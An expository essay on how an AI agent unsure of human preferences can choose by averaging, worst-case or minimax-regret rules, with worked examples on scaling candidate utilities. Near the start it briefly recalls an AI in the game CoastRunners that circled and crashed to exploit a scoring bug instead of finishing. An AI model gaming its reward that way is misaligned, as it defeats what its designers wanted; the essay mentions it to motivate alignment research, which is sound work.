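# Worst-case and averaging decision rules for an agent uncertain about human preferences

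## The choice facing an agent that does not know what people want

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it lacks relevant information. Textbook cases concern an agent that knows its own goals but is unsure about the world, such as a cook who wonders whether the next egg is rotten. An agent that acts for someone else may also not know what that person wants, as is often true of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that handles complaints or runs errands. The system cannot simply wait until it has learned everything, because waiting also has consequences.

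The problem matters for AI safety because designers find it hard to write down a goal that leaves nothing out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, recall an AI system that played the racing game CoastRunners. It never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. One response is to have the machine learn the goal. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe this as the AI assistance problem, in which an assistant must help a human get what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. They build on three principles from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what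 those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The principles do not specify how the machine should act while several accounts of the person's preferences still fit the behaviour it has observed.

An agent with several possible accounts of what people want could choose the action with the highest average value across those accounts, weighting each by its probability (the averaging rule). It could instead choose the action that does best under the account least favourable to that action (the worst-case rule, or maximin). Or it could choose the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an action falls short of the best available under a given account (minimax regret).

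### Utilities, probabilities and plans

All three rules start from a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome so that, of any two outcomes, the person prefers the one with the higher number. The numbers also determine which gambles the person should take. If a gamble leads to outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility, in the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), is

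EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

If half the tickets in a lottery pay $100, a fifth pay $200 and the remaining three in ten pay $300, the expected utility of a ticket is 50 + 40 + 90 = 180 for someone who values every dollar equally. Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

A person's choices among gambles determine their utility function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The choice of zero point and unit doesn't affect what an agent does if it uses a single utility function. But an agent that compares two utility functions has to decide how large a unit of one is relative to a unit of the other, and that decision can change what it does.

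A candidate preference is a utility function that the agent thinks may describe what people want. The agent's prior is the probability it gives to each candidate before it sees any evidence. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after an observation is the prior probability that the hypothesis is true and the observation occurs, divided by the prior probability that the observation occurs. A plan is a rule, fixed in advance, for what to do after each possible observation, such as "Refund the customer if the returned product is faulty, and otherwise refuse."

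### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about preferences

In an example from Benavoli and his co-authors, a customer asks an online retailer to refund a product said to be defective. The retailer's representative can refund the money at once, refuse, or have the customer ship the product back for assessment, at a shipping cost of 2 euros. The representative does not know whether the product works or whether the customer is telling the truth, and an assessment would do much to settle these factual questions. But each outcome has two parts, the money gained or lost and whether the decision kept to the returns policy. An AI system making the decision may not know how much money the retailer would give up to keep to the policy, and it cannot learn this by inspecting the product.

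Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, draw the same distinction between state uncertainty, which concerns how the world is, and what they call ethical uncertainty, which concerns how much value to attach to an outcome. They use "ethical" to cover everything that matters to the person choosing, including morality. A buyer may know every specification of the latest Porsche and the latest Ferrari and still be unsure whether speed matters more than safety. *What ought to be our response to moral uncertainty* (2023), a London School of Economics blog post, traces state uncertainty to a lack of the evidence needed to put precise probabilities on outcomes, and ethical uncertainty to a lack of the experience needed to put a determinate value on them.

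One objection to treating preferences as special is that, for an agent acting on behalf of others, what those others want seems to be just another fact to estimate. Bradley and Drechsler grant that this has some plausibility. A policy-maker who knows exactly what a policy will do may still be unsure how the people affected will judge it, which is uncertainty about a fact concerning those people. If every case were like this, the agent could put a prior on the candidate preferences, watch what people do and apply Bayes' rule. But there are at least three reasons why the agent may have no probabilities to start from, or none that others would accept.

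To apply Bayes' rule, the agent needs to know how likely each observation would be under each candidate preference, and behaviour alone cannot supply this. Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a pair: a reward function (their version of a utility function) and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. For example, someone who wants a thing and pursues it competently acts exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always acts against their own wishes. Favouring the simpler explanation does not help, because the two pairs are about equally complex. An agent that can predict everything a person will do may therefore still be unable to tell what the person wants. It also needs an assumption about how people's actions relate to their wishes, which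 Armstrong and Mindermann argue no amount of observation can provide. They do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that they share assumptions of this kind. Still, the agent's probabilities will be no better than the assumptions its designers build in.

An agent may also not know what people want because they may have no settled preference. Bradley and Drechsler give the example of someone choosing between the violin and fencing. Each pursuit teaches a person to appreciate its own skills, so the tastes they would use to judge the choice depend partly on which one they choose. Bradley and Drechsler add that questions of value are so much harder to settle than questions of fact that we normally face them under severe uncertainty, where we know only enough to make a partial or imprecise judgement.

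An AI system usually acts for more than one person. People who agree on all the facts can disagree about what matters, and there may be no neutral way to decide how much weight each view should get. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the research organisation RAND includes this kind of disagreement in its definition of deep uncertainty, which exists when experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, how likely its drivers are, or how to value the outcomes. In short, it is uncertainty for which no single probability distribution is justified or agreed.

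None of this shows that assigning probabilities is a mistake. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising expected utility under a single set of probabilities. The dispute is over whether an agent that knows very little must satisfy those conditions. Bradley and Drechsler compare a person who has tossed a coin a thousand times and found it fair with a person about to toss a coin of unknown bias. Both might put the chance of heads at one half, but the second person has almost no evidence for that figure and may reasonably decline to settle on any.

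An agent that does not commit to a single probability distribution over preferences can use several, known as a set of priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one of the distributions. The agent can also do without probabilities over preferences and keep only a list of candidates, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Each piece of feedback from a person, such as the statement that one course of events is no better than another, rules out the reward functions that conflict with it. Those that remain are equally plausible. According to the paper, most existing methods arbitrarily pick one of them and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli have no distribution over the remaining functions, so they instead choose the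 option with the smallest worst-case loss.

### Three rules applied to one choice

A small example from a proposal for an AI system that would have little impact on the world allows an exact comparison of the rules. It has two candidate preferences, v1 and v2, and three outcomes, x1, x2 and x3. For instance, an assistant might be buying a car for somebody who cares mostly about speed (v1) or mostly about safety (v2), and the choices are a fast car, a safe car and a compromise.

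| Outcome | Worth under v1 | Worth under v2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 5 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 5 |
| x3 | 3 | 3 |

The table takes for granted that a unit under v1 counts for as much as a unit under v2.

The agent may also receive a signal, o1 or o2, before it chooses. If v1 is the true preference, the signal is o1 with probability 0.75, and if v2 is the true preference, it is o2 with probability 0.75. By Bayes' rule, an agent that initially considered v1 and v2 equally likely should assign v1 a probability of 0.75 after seeing o1. The 0.75 used for the signals is an assumption about how people's behaviour reflects their wishes, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say observation cannot provide. If the designers had set this figure at 0.25, o1 would be evidence for v2.

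Suppose first that no signal is coming. Let p be the probability the agent gives to v1 being the true preference.

| Outcome | Expected utility | Lowest worth | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 5p | 0 | 5 |
| x2 | 5(1 − p) | 0 | 5 |
| x3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Under the averaging rule, the agent's choice depends on p. The expected utility of x1 exceeds 3 when p is above 0.6, and that of x2 exceeds 3 when p is below 0.4. Between those values, the agent chooses x3. At exactly 0.4 or 0.6, two outcomes tie.

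The worst-case rule does not use p. x1 yields 0 if v2 is true, x2 yields 0 if v1 is true, and x3 yields 3 in either case, so the agent chooses x3. Tossing a coin between x1 and x2 would be worse, since it gives an expected 2.5 whichever preference is true.

For minimax regret, the agent subtracts each outcome's value from the best value available under the same preference, which here is 5 in both columns. Choosing x1 forgoes 5 if v2 is true, while choosing x3 forgoes 2 under either preference, so the agent again chooses x3. The two cautious rules agree here because the best available value is the same under every candidate preference, so the outcome with the smallest maximum regret also has the highest guaranteed value. They can disagree when more can be gained under one preference than under the other.

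A largest regret of 2 out of a possible 5 is a good result, but it depends on the list of candidate reward functions being short. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues showing that if every reward function remains possible, then whatever the agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret any behaviour could incur. Caution therefore helps little until something has narrowed the list.

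An agent with a credence of 0.9 in v1 expects 4.5 from x1 and 3 from x3. If it follows a cautious rule, it chooses x3 and gives up 1.5 on average to avoid a one-in-ten chance of getting nothing. That is a large loss if the 0.9 rests on good evidence. If the 0.9 is little better than a guess, the loss is harder to judge, though x3 would be the better choice on average only if the correct credence were below 0.6.

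The rules disagree more sharply if the compromise, x3, is worth 2 under each preference instead of 3. Whatever credences the agent has in v1 and v2, either x1 or x2 then has an expected utility of at least 2.5, so an averaging agent never chooses x3. An agent that follows either cautious rule still chooses x3 if it has only the three outcomes to choose from.

With the original numbers, however, someone who watches the agent choose x3 cannot tell which rule it follows, because a worst-case agent chooses x3 and so does an averaging agent with a credence between 0.4 and 0.6. The differences begin to appear when the agent can learn. With two possible signals and three outcomes, there are nine plans to compare, and a worst-case agent may adopt one and then want to abandon it once the signal arrives.

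The designers of such an agent therefore have to start by stating the candidate preferences and putting them on a common scale, so that a rule can operate on them. Then they choose a rule and check whether an agent that follows it would still carry out its own plan whatever it observes. If it would not, they have to repair the rule or restrict where the agent uses it. It makes sense to test the result only after that in trained systems, where the candidates are themselves estimates and the agent's calculations are approximate.

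## Listing the candidate preferences and putting them on a common scale

The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so ratings of 5, 0 and 3 for the fast car, the safe car and the compromise describe the same buyer as ratings of −5, −10 and −7, or of 50, 0 and 30. But an agent with several candidate preferences may buy a different car depending on which set of numbers its designers use.

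### What a change of scale does to each rule

In the car example, the fast car (x1), the safe car (x2) and the compromise (x3) are worth 5, 0 and 3 under v1, and 0, 5 and 3 under v2. Suppose the designers lower every value in v2 by 10, to −10, −5 and −7. The buyer's wishes haven't changed, but every car now scores lower under v2 than under v1, so a worst-case agent considers only v2 and buys the safe car. An averaging agent's choice stays the same, because every car's expected utility falls by the same amount, 10(1 − p). Regret also stays the same, because it is the difference between two values of one function and both have dropped by 10.

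Suppose the designers instead multiply the original v2 by 10, which gives 0, 50 and 30. An averaging agent with a credence of one half in each candidate expects 2.5 from the fast car, 25 from the safe car and 16.5 from the compromise, so it buys the safe car. It would buy the fast car only if its credence in v1 were above about 0.94, up from 0.6 before the multiplication.

The cautious rules are easiest to compare if the agent may randomise. A worst-case agent mixes the fast car with the compromise. If it buys the fast car with probability q, its expected value is 3 + 2q under v1 and 30(1 − q) under v2. The lower of these is highest when they are equal, at q = 27/32, which guarantees an expected value of about 4.69. An agent following minimax regret mixes the safe car with the compromise. If it buys the safe car with probability q, its expected regret is 2 + 3q under v1 and 20(1 − q) under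 v2. Its maximum expected regret is lowest when these are equal, at q = 18/23.

| Change to v2 | Averaging, even credence | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x3 | x3 | x3 |
| Lower by 10 | x3 | x2 | x3 |
| Multiply by 10 | x2 | x1 with probability 27/32, otherwise x3 | x2 with probability 18/23, otherwise x3 |

Multiplying v2 by 10 therefore moves the worst-case agent towards v1, which has the smaller numbers, and the other two agents towards v2. The two cautious rules, worst-case and minimax regret, respond differently because they place the zero differently. No value in the example is negative, so the preference with small numbers scores low, and the worst-case agent tries to raise that score. Minimax regret is equivalent to the worst-case rule with the zero at each preference's best option. Every other option then counts as a loss, and multiplying v2 by 10 makes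 its losses the largest.

### What behaviour leaves open

The agent cannot work out the right scale just by watching people. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) calculated what unlimited data of various kinds would reveal about a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of a task. Even perfect demonstrations cannot distinguish two functions that make the same actions best. Choices between gambles reveal more, but they do not determine the function's unit. They also cannot detect a bonus that is added on entering a state and subtracted, with suitable discounting, on leaving it, because the two amounts cancel out over the whole task.

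Comparisons are a common source of data for training AI systems. A person sees two courses of action and picks the better one. If people never made mistakes, their answers would give an order and leave the unit open. Mistakes are informative because people presumably make more of them when the options are close. In the usual model, the probability of picking the better option is

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

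where Δ is the difference in value and β is how reliably the person chooses. Suppose a buyer picks the fast car over the compromise three times out of four. Then βΔ is about 1.1. That fits a difference of 2 and a β of 0.55, but it fits a difference of 20 and a β of 0.055 equally well. So the factor of 10 that changed every agent's choice above is something the data cannot reveal unless the designers assume a value for β. Skalse and his co-authors find that comparisons do fix the scale once β is known, but they caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

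Newer work has run into the same limit. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) handles it by assuming that one component of the raters' reliability is known in advance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the overall scale by convention. The zero point of the scale is just as hard to find. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), comparisons of a language model's responses can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward, and this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The constant doesn't matter when an agent ranks responses to one prompt with one reward function. But if the agent takes the lowest score from several reward functions, one of them may control the choice only because its constant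 is low.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, model the value of a response as normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation specific to that response. They prove that comparisons alone cannot determine the level of the means or the joint scale of the means and deviations, so they also collect labels that say whether a response clears each of two fixed thresholds. If a response clears a threshold at 0 about 84% of the time and a threshold at 1 half the time, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 1. Two thresholds are always enough to determine both values. But this works because somebody has declared where the thresholds lie, and two people who mean different things by "good" would still be on different scales.

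Designers still face this problem if they list every reward function that fits the data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups all the reward functions that a learner could arrive at from unlimited data of a given kind, and such a group could serve as the list of candidates. But if the zero point is not fixed, the group contains copies of each function shifted down without limit, so no option has a lowest value. If the unit is not fixed, the group contains ever larger copies of each function, so any option that falls short of the best under at least one function has unlimited regret. Designers therefore need to fix the scale before they can apply either cautious rule to the list.

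A reward function that works well in one environment may also fail in another. Suppose an action leads to two results equally often during training. The agent can then infer only the average of their rewards from behaviour, so rewards of 10 and 0 fit as well as 0 and 10. If the action always leads to the first result once the system is in use, the agent does not know whether to expect 10 or 0. Skalse and his co-authors prove more generally that the learned reward can be almost anything wherever the new environment behaves differently. An agent's list should therefore keep candidates that were interchangeable in training if they differ where the agent will act.

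### Choosing a zero point and a unit

One option is to give the status quo a value of zero under every candidate. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot that treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, and then plans for the worst case. An appendix shows that the choice of zero matters, because the robot takes an action worth zero under every candidate unless some other action is better under all of them. Likewise, in the car example, the worst-case agent buys whichever car is set to zero under every candidate, whether that is the fast car, the safe car or the compromise.

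The designers should therefore choose a meaningful zero. The paper suggests either the robot's initial state, so that the robot stays where it is when it is very unsure, or what it would have done in training. If the zero is the status quo, a worst-case agent never chooses an option that is worse than the status quo in expectation under any listed preference. This is true whatever the units, because multiplying by a positive number cannot turn a gain into a loss. But the method favours the status quo, however bad it is, and may leave the agent unable to act. It also doesn't help with averaging or minimax regret, which need a common unit and are unaffected by the choice of zero.

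Philosophers have studied the choice of unit because people who are unsure which moral theory is true may want to average over several. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that a theory measured in "micro-utils" would then get undue weight against one measured in "utils".

The simplest answer is equal range, which scores each candidate's worst option 0 and its best option 1. This would undo both of the changes made to v2 above. But *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives a case where equal range produces a very bad result. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. Equal range makes the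 lie as bad under the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian one, so she must tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%.

Equal variance avoids much of this by dividing each function by its standard deviation across the options. A theory that sorts everything into "forbidden" and "allowed" has most of its values far from the mean, so the division shrinks it more than a theory with a few extreme values. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss this method as variance voting in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The argument for it is that a function giving every option the same value has no influence on the choice, so a function's influence can be measured by its distance from the nearest such function. If each function is a point in a space with one dimension per option, this distance is proportional to the function's standard deviation.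 Equalising the variances therefore gives every candidate equal influence, or "equal say". This argument depends on using straight-line distance. If distance instead means the largest difference on any single option, the same reasoning supports equal range.

Both methods depend on which options are included. Suppose a fourth car comes on the market that is worth −20 under v1 and 0 under v2. No sensible agent would buy it, but it stretches the range of v1 from 5 to 25. Equal range then gives v1's other differences a fifth of their previous weight, and an averaging agent with even credence switches from the compromise to the safe car. Equal variance has the same effect. *Statistical normalization methods* proves that any such method, if applied separately to each choice, can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. It therefore recommends computing the variance once, over all the choices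 the agent might ever face, though it says this is much harder in practice. Even so, Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation can prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person finds at all credible.

Giving each candidate preference equal influence may also be the wrong aim. An assistant ordering lunch may not know whether a guest slightly prefers meat or has taken a religious vow against eating it. Scaling the two candidates to have equal influence over this menu gives the slight preference as much weight as the vow. Unequal weights can be unfair when the preferences belong to different people, but these are hypotheses about one person, and if one hypothesis implies higher stakes, the agent should usually take that into account.

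If the candidates share a unit of measurement, such as money, the agent can use that instead and ask what the buyer would pay under each candidate to swap one car for another. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, generalise this idea and call utility functions comparable when they have a common unit. They show that adding up ordinary expected utilities, adding up utilities with equal ranges and multiplying people's gains can all be understood as adding up comparable utilities, with different units. Often more than one unit is possible, and the choice between them has to rest on economic or ethical considerations. For an AI system, the best choice seems to be a unit that the people concerned accept or, failing that, equal variance over a broad set of choices.

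### When the list is wrong

A worst-case guarantee covers only the preferences on the list. Suppose the buyer's true preference is not listed: they care most about looks, and the compromise is worth −20 to them. The worst-case agent still buys it, because every listed preference values it at 3 or more. An averaging agent that gave the true preference zero probability does no better, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. More evidence only makes the agent more confident in whichever listed candidate fits least badly. *Inverse Reward Design* likewise says that its method cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives weight to the true reward function or a reasonable approximation of it.

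Making the list longer brings in absurd candidates. Armstrong and Mindermann's reading of a person as always acting against their own wishes would add v1 and v2 with every sign reversed. A worst-case agent that may randomise then tosses a coin to choose between the fast car and the safe one, because the coin toss has a worst expected score of −2.5 and the compromise has a worst score of −3. Yet under both sensible candidates, v1 and v2, the compromise is worth 3 and the coin toss 2.5. An averaging agent that gives the reversed candidates a combined probability of 1% still buys the compromise.

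Averaging is vulnerable to absurd candidates that assign enormous utilities. A candidate with a probability of one in a thousand that values the fast car at 10,000 and the others at 0 adds 10 to the fast car's expected utility, which is more than the total expected utility of any other car. Minimax regret is even more vulnerable, because it doesn't weight the 10,000 by its probability. Designers using a cautious rule therefore have to decide which candidates to leave out, while those using averaging can include doubtful candidates as long as they limit their scale.

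### Whether values have a common scale at all

All of this assumes that a common scale makes sense. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that human values may be incommensurable, so that even one person's preferences don't fit on a single scale. Someone torn between violin and fencing lessons may not think them equally good, since making the fencing lessons a euro cheaper would not settle the choice. They suggest representing such preferences by several numbers or by a range, and using reward learning only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, defends averaging but grants that it is controversial to assume that different kinds of moral value can be added together.

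One reply is that the agent has to act, and any action will imply some exchange rate. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, make this precise with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the decision-maker and all the theories satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the decision-maker respects any preference the theories share, then its choices maximise a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. However, the theorem does not specify the weights, and Zhi-Xuan and her co-authors deny that a rational agent has to satisfy the axioms. The objection that there may be no correct exchange rate to discover seems right, but the agent still has to choose one when the candidates disagree.

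Some comparisons may still be possible. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* proposes looking for groups of moral theories that share enough principles to be compared. An agent can also, without a common scale, discard any option that another option or a gamble beats under every candidate, though this eliminates nothing in the car example.

Designers can at least check how much the scale matters. If they multiply v2 by some number, an averaging agent with even credence keeps buying the compromise as long as the number is between two thirds and one and a half. A minimax regret agent that does not randomise does so between 0.4 and 2.5. A worst-case agent that cannot randomise buys the compromise whatever the number, but switches if the designers add or subtract more than 3 from v2. If every defensible scale falls within these limits, the designers do not have to settle on one. Otherwise,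 their choice of scale determines which car the agent buys, and they would do better to ask the buyer.

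## Choosing by the average over candidate preferences

An averaging agent needs a credence in each candidate preference as well as a common scale. Write P(v) for the agent's credence in candidate v, P(o | v) for the probability of observation o if v is true, and π(o) for the option that plan π selects after o. The expected utility of the plan is then

EU(π) = Σᵥ P(v) Σₒ P(o | v) v(π(o)).

For each plan and each candidate, the agent multiplies the value of each response by the probability of the observation that triggers it and adds up the results. It then averages these sums across the candidates, using its credences as weights, and adopts the plan with the highest average.

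The car example takes its numbers from *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI* and has nine plans. The signal, which might be the buyer's answer to a question, points to v1 if it is o1 and to v2 if it is o2, and it is right three times in four.

| After o1 | After o2 | Expected worth under v1 | Expected worth under v2 | Credence in v1 at which the plan is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x1 | 5 | 0 | above 9/11 |
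| x1 | x3 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2/3 to 9/11 |
| x1 | x2 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| x3 | x2 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 2/11 to 1/3 |
| x2 | x2 | 0 | 5 | below 2/11 |
| x3 | x1 | 3.5 | 0.75 | none |
| x3 | x3 | 3 | 3 | none |
| x2 | x3 | 0.75 | 3.5 | none |
| x2 | x1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | none |

With equal credences, the agent follows the signal and expects 3.75. Without a signal it would buy the compromise and expect 3, so the signal is worth 0.75 to it. An agent with a credence of 0.9 in v1 buys the fast car whatever the signal is, so the signal is worth nothing to it.

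The agent never wants to abandon its plan after an observation. Bayes' rule gives P(v) P(o | v) = P(o) P(v | o), so the formula above can be rearranged as

EU(π) = Σₒ P(o) Σᵥ P(v | o) v(π(o)).

Each response π(o) appears in only one term of the outer sum, so the best plan contains, for every possible observation, the response that an agent with updated credences would choose. This property, called dynamic consistency, depends on the scale staying fixed. If the designers rescale the candidates whenever a car sells out, v changes between planning and acting, and the agent may abandon its plan.

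### The preference as one more unknown

Under this rule, the agent treats the true preference like any other fact it doesn't know. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, applied this idea to people who are unsure of their own tastes and learn about them from experience. An agent that can't learn acts as if it were certain of the average utilities. With even credence in the candidates, it acts exactly like an agent that is certain the three cars are worth 2.5, 2.5 and 3. If the agent can learn, its first choice also affects what it will know later. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), Cyert and DeGroot therefore describe early exploration as an investment in information.

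Boutilier (2003) calls the quantity "expected expected utility", because the agent averages once over what may happen and again over which utility function is right. Boutilier warns that the resulting decisions depend on how the designers represent each function, and looks for conditions under which the rule is sensible. One condition is that all candidates have the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, which gives them two fixed points in common. The car example fails this condition because v1 and v2 rank different cars best.

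### Savage's axioms

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* opens with the simplest argument for averaging, which is that a decision rule should consider every outcome an act might have, not only the best, worst or likeliest, and should weight each outcome in proportion to its probability. This is appealing, but someone who favours a cautious rule would reject the proportional weighting.

Savage tried to derive the weights from conditions on choice. One of his axioms is that the agent can rank any two options, which people who think values are incommensurable deny. The most disputed axiom is the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options have the same result in some circumstances, that shared result should not affect which one the agent prefers.

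The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised an example with coloured balls that works just as well with preferences. An assistant has to order lunch for one of 90 employees, picked at random. Thirty of them eat only vegetables. The other 60 eat either only fish or only meat, and nobody knows how many eat each. The assistant can order vegetables, which have a one-in-three chance of suiting the employee, or fish, which has a chance between zero and two in three. Many people would order the vegetables. Now suppose the caterer adds a meat dish to either order. Fish and meat together have a two-in-three chance of suiting the employee, while vegetables and meat have a chance between one in three and certainty. Many people would now order the fish.

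The meat dish adds the same thing to both orders, so switching from vegetables to fish violates the sure-thing principle. No single probability distribution can account for both choices, because an averaging assistant orders vegetables in the first case only if it expects fewer than 30 of the employees to eat fish, and orders fish in the second only if it expects more than 30.

Someone who makes the switch is choosing known odds both times, which seems a reasonable thing to want. A defender of Savage can still argue that the switch is irrational by supposing that the assistant learns, just before ordering, whether the guest eats meat. If the guest does, the meat dish alone determines the outcome. If not, the assistant faces the same choice between vegetables and fish in both cases, so in one of them it must go against its original preference. It can avoid this only by letting the choice depend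 on what it would have served a guest who ate meat. This argument has some force for an agent that expects to learn, but much less for one that chooses once and learns nothing.

Another difficulty arises when the agent is uncertain about the preference itself. Savage assumed that an outcome is worth the same whatever the state of the world, but the fast car is worth 5 if v1 is true and 0 if v2 is. Without this assumption, an agent's choices can still fit a weighted sum of the candidates, but they don't reveal how much of each weight is probability and how much is scale. For example, suppose an agent has equal credence in v1 and v2, and its designers have multiplied v2 by 10. It buys the same cars, before and after any signal, as an agent that uses the original scale and has a credence of 10/11 in v2. Consistent choices therefore can't show what the agent's credences are, let alone whether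 the designers chose the right ones.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue more generally that theorems of this kind cannot justify the rule that people should maximise expected utility. Similarly, Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that an AI system that obeys the axioms maximises some utility function, but that this function could still lead it to kill everyone. The axioms are best read as a case against certain inconsistencies, and they give little help in deciding what an assistant should put into the average.

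### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald offered a different argument, based on results rather than axioms. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well under every candidate and better under at least one. In the table above, following the signal dominates the last four plans. The five undominated plans are exactly those that are best at some credence.

Wald's theorem generalises this pattern. Duanmu and Roy (2016) state in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that, for a finite list of possibilities, every undominated plan is Bayesian, meaning that it maximises expected utility under some prior. Conversely, every plan that is Bayesian under a prior giving each possibility some weight is undominated. Without that condition on the prior, a Bayesian plan can be dominated. For example, an agent certain of v1 would not care whether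 it bought a fast car or an equally fast car that was also safe, so it might buy the dominated one.

*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) describes the geometry behind the proof. Each plan is a point on a graph, with its worth under v1 on one axis and its worth under v2 on the other. If the agent may randomise, it can also reach every point between these, so the reachable points form a convex region. The undominated plans lie on the region's upper right edge. A straight line can be drawn through any point on that edge so that the whole region lies on one side of it, and the line's slope gives the prior under which that plan is best.

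The agent's freedom to randomise is essential. Suppose there is no signal and the compromise car is worth only 2 under each preference. Then no prior favours the compromise. Neither of the other cars dominates it alone, but a coin toss between them does.

Duanmu and Roy explain that when there are infinitely many candidates, as there usually are when a preference has a continuous parameter, an undominated plan may not be Bayesian. Under some regularity conditions it is at least a limit of Bayesian plans, but such limits can be dominated. They prove that undominated and Bayesian plans again match closely if the space of possibilities is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and results vary continuously across it.

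For an agent unsure what people want, the theorem's more serious limitation is that it does not select a prior. *On Experiments* (2025) concludes from the theorem that Bayesian methods supply every rule a sensible decision-maker should use. That is true in the finite case, but the Bayesian rules can include plans that a worst-case agent would also choose. In the table, following the signal guarantees more than any other plan, and a Bayesian agent would also choose it at any credence between one third and two thirds.

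The class of undominated rules can even include every rule. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) considers a policy-maker who must decide from a study's results whether to adopt a treatment. If unlimited data would reveal the treatment's effect, any rule other than "treat if the result exceeds a certain threshold" is dominated. If even unlimited data would only narrow the effect to a range, no rule is dominated in the paper's setting.

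Preferences are often in this position, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal how people's actions relate to their wishes. Suppose the agent in the car example doesn't know whether the signal is right three times in four or wrong three times in four. Doing the opposite of what the signal suggests is worth 3.75 if the signal is usually wrong, and always buying the compromise is worth 3 in every case. All nine plans are now undominated and each is best under some prior, so Wald's theorem still holds but no longer excludes any of them.

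### How much the prior matters

Without a signal, an averaging agent buys the compromise if its credence in v1 is 0.59 and the fast car if it is 0.61. If designers have no good grounds for either figure, the agent's choice depends on an arbitrary number.

Small errors near a threshold reduce the average value only slightly. If the right credence is 0.61 and the agent uses 0.59, it picks the compromise, worth 3, over the fast car, worth 3.05 on average, and so loses 0.05. Large errors lose more. If the right credence is 0.35 and the agent uses 0.65, it buys a fast car worth 1.75 on average when the safe car is worth 3.25.

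Evidence can also make up for a bad prior. If the signals are independent, each o1 triples the odds of v1 and each o2 divides them by three. An agent that begins with a credence of 0.1 in v1 reaches 0.75 once it has seen three more o1s than o2s. But if the designers have reversed which signal indicates which preference, more evidence makes the agent more confident in the wrong preference. The usual argument that enough evidence outweighs the prior therefore applies to the credences in v1 and v2, but not to the assumptions about how behaviour depends on preferences.

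Putting probabilities on the credences themselves doesn't help. Suppose the designers think the right credence is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. For a single buyer, the agent then buys the compromise, just as it would if it had excellent evidence for a credence of 0.5. Yet it would have bought the safe car at a credence of 0.3 and the fast car at 0.7. Designers can at least report the range of priors over which the choice stays the same. In this example, a signal widens that range from 0.4–0.6 to about 0.33–0.67.

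### Small probabilities of enormous stakes

A very unlikely candidate can dominate the average, as the one that valued the fast car at 10,000 did, and sometimes it should. If a guest has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deadly nut allergy, and a reaction is 10,000 times as bad as a dull lunch, the assistant should leave out the nuts. Averaging goes wrong when nobody has a reason to believe a candidate's large numbers.

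Capping utilities limits the damage, but the cap also applies to real dangers. If nuts improve the lunch by 1 and the cap on any loss is 500, the allergy's expected loss falls from 10 to 0.5, so the assistant serves the nuts.

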